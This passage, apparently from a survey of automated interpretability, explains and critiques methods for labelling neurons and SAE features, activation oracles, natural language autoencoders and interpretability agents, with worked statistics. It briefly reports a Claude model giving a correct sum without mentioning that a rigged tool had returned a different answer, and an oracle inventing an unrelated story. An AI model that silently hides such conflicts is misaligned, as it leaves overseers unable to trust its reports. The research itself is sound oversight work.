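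2. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and a text, and have it simulate the neuron by predicting the activation at each token.
3. Compute the correlation between the simulated activations s and the true activations a.

The correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

where ā and s̄ are averages. It is 1 when the two sets of values rise and fall in exact proportion. Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Then r = 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97. The simulation missed the weaker activation completely, but this hardly lowered the score because the strongest activation dominates the calculation.

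Bills and colleagues also tried a score based on intervention. They replaced the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 with the simulated ones and measured how far the output changed, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average activation. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, but it takes a lot of compute. They mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

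The scores were low. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's post of the same title, most of these neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many other neurons that were. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the networks being explained got larger.

GPT-4's explanations were also worse than human-written ones. The people in the main comparison were contractors, so the result doesn't show how far GPT-4 fell short of an interpretability expert.

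Part of the problem was that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them. Bills and colleagues therefore looked for directions that are easier to explain. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to better match the simulated activations, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. But the procedure changes the direction to fit the explanation, so a high score is not evidence that the network uses that direction.

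### Scoring a label as a classifier

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, took their directions from SAEs instead. Their pipeline, released as an open-source library called Delphi, ran a network on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled each feature from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. The researchers estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200.

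This procedure doesn't work well for some features. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the sample, so there were no examples to show the explainer. A feature that depends on text hundreds of tokens earlier will probably get a poor label, because the excerpts are too short to include that text.

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should above all help predict whether a feature is active, since SAE features are inactive on almost all text. Their detection score measures how well a judge model, given only the label, distinguishes excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that do not. Their fuzzing score works on single tokens, measuring how well the judge can identify whether the tokens marked in each excerpt are the ones that activate the feature.

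In this invented example of detection, the feature is active on words for frozen precipitation, and the judge is a model that applies each label correctly.

| Text | Feature active? | Judge given "words about weather" | Judge given "the word 'snow'" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy snow closed the pass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snow lay on the roof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The snow melted by noon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
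| Hail dented the car | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sleet fell all morning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rain is forecast for Friday | No | Yes | No |
| A warm wind blew from the south | No | Yes | No |
| The bank raised its rates | No | No | No |
| She plays the cello | No | No | No |
| Add two cups of flour | No | No | No |
| Correct answers | | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Both labels score 0.8, although "words about weather" is too broad and "the word 'snow'" is too narrow. The difference appears only when the activating and inactive texts are scored separately. The broad label is correct for all five activating texts but only three of the five inactive ones, while the narrow label is correct for three of the activating texts and all five inactive ones. The label "snow, hail or sleet" would score 1.0.

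Fuzzing exposes mistakes that detection misses. The label "sentences about wintry conditions" could score perfectly in detection on these ten texts. But if one copy of the first sentence has "snow" marked and another has "pass" marked, the judge can't tell from the label which is right. Conversely, a label that names the right tokens without the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

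Labels often score about as well as the two in the table. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its labels are faithful. That conclusion seems generous, because if half of the texts activate the feature, a judge who guesses will score 0.5, and one who scores 0.75 is still wrong about a quarter of the texts.

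Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with people's ratings of 81 labels. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for the older simulation score. Fuzzing therefore matched the ratings more closely than simulation did, and detection matched them about as closely. Both cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. But the raters judged how well a label fitted a text, so their ratings don't show whether the label describes what the feature does in the network.

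Another way to score a label is to write new texts based on it and see whether they activate the neuron or feature. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method of this kind, Summarize and Score, which its inventors tested on artificial modules with known labels. It recovered 88% of the labels, and about 67% when the inventors added a lot of noise or restricted the texts it could learn from. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the texts came from the same dataset as the labels.

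### Which texts the explainer sees

The explainer's label depends on which texts it is shown. Suppose that "snow" activates a feature most strongly, and "hail" and "sleet" activate it weakly. An explainer shown only the strongest examples will probably write "the word 'snow'". Including examples from the whole range of activation makes this mistake less likely, but the explainer then has more variety to cover and may write something as vague as "words about weather".

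Paulo and colleagues measured this trade-off on more than 500 features. Labels based on only the strongest examples scored lower on average, in both detection and fuzzing, than labels based on examples from the whole range. The labels from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive texts but missed more of the weakly activating ones. Sampling the range at random gave similar results to taking equal numbers of examples from each tenth of it.

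The mistake doesn't show up in the score if the scoring texts are also the ones with the strongest activations. If all five activating texts in the table had contained "snow", the narrow label would have scored 1.0. Bills and colleagues had found that GPT-4's explanations scored higher when it was given the strongest examples rather than random ones, but some of their scores also gave extra weight to strong activations.

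Showing the explainer texts on which the feature is inactive can prevent labels that are too broad. For example, if "Rain is forecast for Friday" is among the inactive texts, the explainer has a reason to reject the label "words about weather". *Group-SAE* (2024) describes giving the explainer ten activating texts and ten random ones. But few random texts are near misses like the one about rain, so they are less helpful for narrowing a label.

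The same problem affects scoring. Suppose 10,000 of a million texts are about weather, and 100 of those activate the feature. A test with 100 activating texts and 100 random inactive ones will include about one inactive text about weather. The broad label "weather" will therefore get about 199 of the 200 texts right, even though 99% of the texts that fit it don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive texts needs refinement. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them, a first step towards the agents described in the next section.

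Other changes helped less. A blog post by EleutherAI, the group behind Delphi, describes a prompt that has the model list interesting tokens, shared properties and the tokens that the neuron promotes before it writes a label. Paulo and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly improve the labels written by Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not raise the scores much either, and labels written by a human scored about the same as those of both models. Perhaps the excerpts limit what a person or a model can infer from them.

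None of these steps uses knowledge of the network's architecture. The language model can propose a very wide range of hypotheses, but it has little theory to narrow them down. Delphi's prompt presents the task as finding patterns in text. The neuron described above responded to "x" and might have been counting previous x's. An expert could rule out counting by knowing what the network's earlier layers can pass on, but Delphi's explainer could do so only if it happened to see a text that counting doesn't fit.

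### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A label can correctly predict a neuron's activations without explaining the neuron's role. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The label "active on full stops" would get a perfect score in either case.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies two tests to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. One of them, the observational test, checks whether a neuron is active on the strings that its explanation picks out. Even among the 0.6% of neurons with the best scores, neurons were active in 64% of the cases where their explanations implied they would be (a precision of 0.64), and the explanations accounted for only half of the cases where the neurons were active (a recall of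 0.50).

The other test checks whether the neuron causally affects how the network uses the concept. For instance, if a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, then replacing its value with the one it takes in a text with a different year should change completions that depend on the year. The paper reports no evidence of this causal role for the neurons tested.

This result is a serious problem for treating the labels as descriptions of the neurons' roles in the network. The labels may still accurately describe what the neurons encode, because if a network spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one of them may have little effect. Part of the failure may therefore be due to studying neurons one at a time.

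Researchers can also label a feature by its effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words connected with reputation. This effect was easy to describe, but the contexts that activate the feature have no simple description, so the label based on those contexts had a detection score of only 0.6.

To score such labels, they had the network write text normally and then with the feature altered. A scorer model estimated the label's probability given each text, and the score is the average difference in log-probability. If the label's probability rises from 1/1,000 after the normal text to 1/100 after the altered text, the difference is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An intervention strong enough to produce the same words every time would be easy to describe whatever the feature was, so scores are comparable only between interventions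 of equal strength. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that seem uninterpretable may only have had the wrong kind of label.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares the usual labels, which describe the inputs that activate a feature, with two kinds that take less computation to produce. One method applies the logit lens to the feature's vector and describes the tokens that the feature promotes. The other runs the model on a few inputs and describes which tokens become more likely when the feature is stronger. These labels help researchers avoid mistaking what activates a feature for what it does, but they don't show when the feature is active. Combinations of all three methods consistently did best, both at predicting what activates a feature and at predicting its effect.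 Combining a description of the activating inputs with a description of the effect sometimes gave a new meaning.

### Explainers trained for the job

Bills and Paulo used general-purpose language models. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, trained models specifically to write and score labels. They labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

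They began by sampling many labels for each neuron and keeping the one with the best simulation score. For one neuron in the last layer, the excerpts that activated it most strongly came from English, Russian and Italian texts on unrelated subjects. Of the five published candidate labels, three described technical terms, official documents or stability and scored 0.08 or less. One about capital letters scored 0.28. The best label, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The explainer's first attempt did not need to be right, because a program could choose among many hypotheses. Peter Lipton's account of how people find explanations has the same two stages of generating candidates and then selecting among them.

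Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring labels for 2,000 neurons and used it to generate 25 candidate labels for every neuron in the model being explained. The best score rose with the number of candidates, following a power law. To keep scoring affordable, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to simulate neurons. The total cost was about 4.6 cents per neuron. An 8-billion-parameter explainer trained on the resulting database scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

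Researchers also labelled a subset of neurons by hand. The machine's labels scored 0.61 on average and the human labels 0.55. One neuron responds to text about reinforcement learning, a way of training models by reward. Its automatic label, which consisted of "technical terms related to reinforcement learning" and three examples, scored 0.83, while a similar human label scored 0.74.

This reverses the result from 2023, when GPT-4 did worse than people, but the comparison gave the machine an advantage. Its labels had been selected using the same kind of score, and the human labels had not. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written labels, so it may have been better at using labels in that style. Of the 25 texts used to choose a label, 20 were those that activated the neuron most strongly, and the rest were random. Choi and colleagues mention cases in which the behaviour they wanted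 to understand depended on weaker activations. The result supports the conclusion that a machine can match people at predicting where a neuron is most active, but it does not show whether either set of labels describes what the neurons do.

### Asking questions about activations

All the methods so far describe one neuron or feature across many texts. A different approach translates the whole activation vector at one point in one text into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on an earlier method, LatentQA, and trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them.

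*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training, in which the oracle learns from conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the tokens that came just before or after the activations. In each case, researchers know the right answer because they know the text that produced the activations. For example, if the text came from an assistant told to talk about quantum mechanics, the oracle should answer "quantum mechanics" when asked about the topic.

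Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on tasks far from their training data. In one test, they studied a model trained to play a guessing game by giving hints about a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game. Oracles trained on a narrow set of tasks often generalised well, and each additional kind of training data improved them further.

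A correct answer may not reveal anything about the model's processing, because the oracle might have reconstructed the surrounding text from the activation and answered from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this text inversion and warns that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. In the guessing game, for example, a person could work out that the word is "tree" by reading enough of the hints. To rule out text inversion, researchers need questions that the text alone can't answer. The paper also finds faults in the conversation data and in the task of predicting nearby tokens. It proposes better conversations and activations from several layers and positions, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised training task.

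The questions can suggest answers. When researchers at Anthropic trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The researchers thought their basic training recipe had probably made these problems worse.

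### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a training signal that doesn't. Their method, developed at Anthropic, resembles an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the list of active features. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a text z. A reconstructor R receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training minimises the average of

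‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the autoencoder's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7.

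This formula does not reward readable or true descriptions. In early experiments, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first trained both parts on its summaries. Training on these summaries alone gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and the later training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries, which are one model's guesses about another, introduce unknown biases.

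Since nobody knows everything an activation encodes, the researchers tested the descriptions on information they could expect the activation to contain. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models studied, though on one classification task the gain was only from 83% to 86%. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all these tests, so they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond the text. Translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them hardly affected the reconstruction, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on their ordinary meaning rather than on a hidden code.

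The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual statements to trust. The share of false statements stayed roughly constant throughout training. A low reconstruction error is therefore evidence for a description as a whole, but not for any one sentence in it. These checks cover only statements about the text, which a reader can verify, and statements about what the model is considering are much harder to check.

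Researchers can test some of these descriptions by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between these activations to the model's own. The model stopped ending the next line with "rabbit", and the rhyme changed as intended about half of the time, although some of the new lines were odd. So the description had captured something that affects the output.

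In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. They recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with other methods.

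They don't claim that the text is an explanation in the mechanistic sense. The verbaliser is a language model that could infer things the activation doesn't contain, and there is no way to tell which part of an activation led to which statement. Each description also applies to only one point in a text. It can mention a planned rhyme, but it can't identify which attention heads moved the information or what algorithm the model used. Even a well-tested description is therefore an observation that still needs a mechanistic explanation.

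The autoencoder's descriptions can nevertheless lead to hypotheses that a researcher would not have thought to test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before anything in the message plausibly suggested it. An oracle asked whether the model takes the user to be Russian might guess yes because of the question, but the autoencoder gets no such cue. The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

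## Agents that propose, test and revise

The autoencoder's descriptions suggested a hypothesis about the stray Russian replies, but people had to test it. An interpretability agent does that part of the work too. It is a language model with tools, usually including a way to run code, that chooses and carries out its own experiments on another network. Most agents follow some version of this loop:

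1. Observe how a component or feature behaves on some inputs.
2. Propose a hypothesis about its role.
3. Choose an experiment whose result the hypothesis predicts.
4. Run the experiment.
5. Keep the hypothesis if the prediction was right. Otherwise revise it and return to step 3.

An agent studying the feature from the previous section, which responds to "snow", "hail" and "sleet", might see three texts that activate it, all containing "snow", and propose the label "the word 'snow'". It predicts that "Snow fell overnight" will activate the feature and that "Hail dented the car" will not. Both activate it, so the agent revises the label to "words for frozen precipitation" and tests "sleet" and "rain". A single-pass explainer shown the same three texts would have stopped at the first label. But the agent discovered its mistake only because it tested a sentence about hail. If it had chosen "The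 bank raised its rates" as the inactive text, both predictions would have been correct and it would have kept the wrong label.

### Hidden functions and vision neurons

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) tested such a loop on problems with known answers. They generated more than 2,000 functions and hid the code from the agent, which could only choose inputs and see the outputs. Some functions do arithmetic and some edit strings. Others imitate a neuron that responds to a subject such as plants, or to either of two subjects. One function returns the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". An agent that tries Japan and Mexico will see two correct capitals and may stop there. Ten countries picked at random would include none from South America about half the time.

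The agents did better than methods that received a fixed set of inputs and outputs, but the best one still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. Some of the scoring is also lenient about such details. If f is the hidden numeric function and g is the agent's code for it, the code passes when

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

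where E is the average over x from −128 to 128. Suppose f(x) is |x|, except that it returns 64 whenever x is between 0 and 20. An agent that answers |x| and misses the exception gets an error of 0.04, which is a pass. FIND asks for the exceptional interval separately.

The next year, many of the same researchers built MAIA, an agent for studying networks that process images (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). MAIA is a vision-language model equipped with the tools that people use for this work. It can look up the images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images from a description, and edit existing ones. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on grass, for example, MAIA can remove the dog or the grass and see which change affects the response. Its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts, both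 for neurons from several trained models and for artificial neurons with known descriptions.

MAIA is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs it for up to 25 rounds, with a prompt that recommends small experiments and tells the agent to update its hypotheses after seeing the results. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o on 100 neurons from each of two vision networks, the loop failed to finish on the first attempt for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in the other, leaving them without descriptions. The descriptions cost $65 and $116 per hundred neurons, including repeat attempts. The researchers had first tried open models, which couldn't do the task, partly because they failed to write code that ran.

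### Competing labels for one feature

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, applied the loop to SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Their system, InterpAgent, keeps several competing hypotheses about a feature. For each one, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, and runs them through the network. It then scores the hypothesis in seven ways:

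- detection and fuzzing scores, adapted from those of Paulo and colleagues
- how much better the activating texts fit the hypothesis than the others do, as rated by a language model
- the same comparison using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning
- a language model's overall rating of the hypothesis
- the size of the difference in activation between the two groups of texts, and its statistical significance

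InterpAgent ranks the hypotheses on each measure and averages the ranks. It finds where the best hypothesis did badly, revises it, and repeats this up to four times in the main experiment. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as responding to more than one thing.

For one feature, the single-pass label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The revised label was about informal French, which the first label didn't mention. An expert reading the same texts would surely have noticed the French, but catching such mistakes automatically is useful when a system has to label thousands of features.

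The main result is about how often a revised hypothesis ranked above the single-pass label that the same model had written. With GPT-4o mini, a revised hypothesis came first for 63.5% of features, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for 79.2%, and with Claude 4 Sonnet for 83.3%. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently beats the single pass. But their appendix shows that up to four revisions competed with one original label:

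| Model and layer | Features | Original label first | Revision 1 first | Revision 2 first | Revision 3 first | Revision 4 first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
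| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

If the original label and its four revisions were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time. Gemini's revisions came first for 238 of 300 features, compared with 240 expected by chance, and Claude's came first for 50 of 60, compared with 48 expected. GPT-4o mini's original label came first nearly twice as often as the 20% expected by chance. These figures are therefore no evidence that revising a label improves it.

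These results don't show that revision is useless either. The 80% chance level assumes that the five candidate labels are all different. If the four revisions are near-paraphrases of one another, they will tend to win or lose together, and chance is closer to 50%. Chance is also lower for any feature where the loop stopped early. But if each round of revision improved the label, later rounds should win more often than earlier ones. This happened slightly with Claude, on only 60 features, and not at all with Gemini. A fairer test would compare only the last revision with the original label, on texts not used to choose either. Another useful comparison would have the model write five labels without running any experiments, since Choi and colleagues had already raised scores just by sampling many labels and keeping the best.

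The scores are noisy. In the French example, two revisions give almost the same explanation, informal French phrases in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, but their effect sizes were 2.53 and −0.72. The first means that the average activation on the two groups of texts differed by about two and a half standard deviations in the predicted direction. The second means that the controls activated the feature more strongly. The fuzzing score is also odd. According to the appendix, InterpAgent marks one or two random tokens in an activating text and asks a judge whether, given the label, those tokens caused the activation. The score is the share of "yes" answers. If a feature activates on "snow" in "Heavy snow closed the pass", a single random mark will miss that word four times out of five, so an accurate label should usually get a "no" and a low score.

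InterpAgent can also look for features to explain, by searching for features or neurons that are more active on one group of prompts than on the others. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried this on a transformer trained to have few connections. Gao and colleagues had already identified, by hand, four neurons in it that are important for closing a quotation in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. InterpAgent found two of the four in under two minutes, whereas the manual analysis had taken about a day. One of the neurons it missed responds to single and double quotation marks alike. The search compared groups of prompts that people had chosen, including one group for each kind of mark, so it could not pick out a neuron that treats the two kinds the same.

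### Explaining the parts of a circuit

A label for one feature doesn't explain how several components work together. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents circuits that had already been localised and asked them to explain each component's role. The researchers built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, from 84 of the InterpBench networks, whose programs are known. The circuits contain 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads, or 163 components in total. They average two components each, although one has ten. Khan and colleagues excluded the indirect-object task because a language model might remember the published circuit.

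Their agent, HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives five examples of the network's inputs and outputs and a list of the components, but no description of the task. It studies one component at a time:

1. It plans an observation, writes code for it, runs the code and summarises the result in words.
2. It proposes a role for the component.
3. It plans an intervention, such as ablation or activation patching, and states what result would support the hypothesis.
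4. It runs the intervention and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. If the result is ambiguous, it should choose "refute".
5. After a refutation, it proposes a new role, taking into account what it has ruled out.

HYVE gets three attempts per component. If none succeeds, it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative answer. In each stage that involves code, it has up to five tries to get the code working. After the last component, it gives each one a tag from a list of five and a one-sentence description of its role, and it states what task the whole network performs.

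One of the networks computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c x a", it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Its circuit consists of an MLP layer and a later attention head. HYVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, first recorded the MLP layer's output on the tokens "x", "c", "a" and "b". The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, while the other three outputs were within 0.07 of one another. HYVE proposed that the layer signals whether the current token is "x".

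This resembles the neuron in the earlier section that might have been detecting "x", rare tokens or single letters. Here the observation rules out single letters, because all four tokens are letters and only "x" gets a different output. HYVE then tested its hypothesis by activation patching, replacing the layer's output at an "x" with its output at a "c", and vice versa. These swaps produced 97% and 99% of the effect that changing the token itself had on the network's answers. HYVE accepted the hypothesis, which was correct, and then correctly identified the task.

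The attention head was harder. One description that HYVE produced says that the head attends mostly to positions with an "x" and outputs the running fraction. The second part is right, but the head really attends equally to every position so far. For "c x a", equal weights of 1/3 give the right answer:

1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3

If the head gave "x" twice as much weight as each other token, the weights would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the answer would be 1/2. No later component in the circuit corrects this, so a researcher could have rejected the description with this arithmetic alone. The attention pattern would also have shown whether the description was right.

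The planned experiment could not have exposed the error. The agent intended to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the effect varied with the fraction of "x" tokens. This would show that the head matters for the running fraction, but it would not test the hypothesis's other claim, about the head's weights, because a head with equal weights and a head that prefers "x" would both produce the expected result.

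### Results by model

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models. The first three rows of this table and the code row cover the whole benchmark. The other two rows come from people's ratings of 17 components.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder 30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
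| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Hypothesis fits the observation (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Experiment tests the hypothesis (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent could score 0.64 without running a single experiment. In this benchmark, three of the tags apply only to MLP layers and the other two only to attention heads. The most common tag for an MLP layer is "mapper", which means that the layer transforms each position separately, and it is correct for 72 of the 120 layers. The most common tag for a head is "aggregator", which means that the head summarises several positions, and it is correct for 32 of the 43 heads. Giving every component the most common tag for its type would therefore be correct for 104 of the 163 components.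 Qwen scored only 0.03 more than this baseline, and Claude 0.15 more.

The description scores are more informative. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each description as wrong, partly right or right, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower rating. These ratings agreed substantially with those of two people who didn't know which model had written each description. A score of 0.59 could mean that 59% of the descriptions were right and the rest wrong, or that fewer were right and many were partly right, like the description of the attention head.

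Khan and colleagues removed the observation stage in one experiment and the testing stage in another to find out how much each part of the loop contributes.

| | Task accuracy: full loop | No observation | No testing | Description quality: full loop | No observation | No testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
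| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Removing either stage lowers task accuracy by at least 0.10 for Claude and Gemini. The differences for GPT-5.4 and Qwen are small enough to be noise. When Khan and colleagues ran HYVE three times on part of the benchmark, GPT-5.4's task accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.04. Testing and revision improved description quality by at most 0.07 for any model, so most of the score came from the first hypothesis.

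### Why the experiments fail

Khan and colleagues conclude that generating a hypothesis may not be the main bottleneck. For each of the three stronger models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses fitted the observation fully and one fitted it partly, for an average score of 1.94. These models lost more points in designing experiments and running the code.

GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but many of them produced no evidence because only about half of its code ran. Claude's code almost always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. The typical coding errors were mundane, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions that were off by one because of the marker at the start of each text. Khan and colleagues think a more restrictive set of tools could prevent many of these errors without changing the loop.

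The comparison between hypotheses and experiments is less clear because the two were scored differently. One of the paper's authors, who could see the correct roles, rated how well the hypotheses fitted the observations. Two people rated the experiments, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. These two raters often disagreed, so keeping the lower score pulled the average down and may explain part of the gap between 1.94 and 1.24.

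An agent without a fixed procedure may not run causal experiments. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with the same Claude model and information that HYVE had. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified the task as often as HYVE did, in about 77% of cases, but did worse on tags and role descriptions. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit, because five examples such as "c x a" may be enough to guess what the network does.

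### What a fitting hypothesis leaves open

A hypothesis that fits the observations satisfies the second line of Peirce's schema, but it can still be false. When HYVE was run without testing, its first hypotheses went straight into the final descriptions, and the three stronger models' descriptions scored between 0.45 and 0.53. On the smaller sample, nearly all of these models' hypotheses had fitted what they observed. The two results cover different numbers of components, but together they suggest that the models often propose hypotheses that are well supported and at least partly wrong.

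A cautious hypothesis can also fit the evidence perfectly and explain very little. If an agent observes that a layer's output is large and proposes that the layer is active, the proposal doesn't go beyond the evidence. The rating penalises unsupported details but doesn't reward useful ones. A researcher who wants an explanation needs the agent to go somewhat beyond what it has observed, and then needs an experiment to test the hypothesis.

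Knowing the architecture would prevent some of the errors. One network labels words such as "offer" and "free" as spam, and its MLP layer detects the spam words. An agent found that the layer was strongly active at every position and proposed that it combines information from previous tokens. An expert who knows that MLP layers work on one position at a time would have rejected the idea before running anything, but the agent planned an experiment, which didn't test this part of the claim. HYVE's prompts give the number of layers and heads but don't mention this restriction. The language model may well have learned it in training and failed to apply it. Writing such rules into the prompt, or having a program check each hypothesis against them, would take little work.

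These results also don't show whether agents can come up with original explanations. People wrote all the short programs behind the benchmark, for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching, and an agent scores well by recovering what they wrote. An agent could do this by proposing only familiar kinds of role. For example, "detects whether the token is 'x'" is the first idea most people would have about that MLP layer. Familiar roles may be enough to explain much of a large network, but they would not have been enough to discover the trigonometry in the modular addition network.

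### Addition in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit that came from ordinary training. Llama-3-8B can complete sums such as "20+30+40=", and Mamidanna and colleagues had found a small part of the network that is sufficient to do so. Khan and colleagues worked out the roles of ten components from this part by hand, using interventions on 99 sums that the model got right. Five attention heads bring the three numbers to the final position, and one MLP layer helps with the calculation. The other four components seem to point towards the answer, but removing any one of them has little effect. The researchers included these four to test whether the agents would wrongly conclude that they matter.

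One example is the last MLP layer. The logit lens, applied to this layer's output, placed the correct answer among the top five tokens for 57% of the sums, but removing the layer lowered the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%. An agent that relies on the logit lens will conclude that this layer produces the answer, unless it also removes the layer and finds that the model is almost as accurate without it.

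Three people rated the descriptions:

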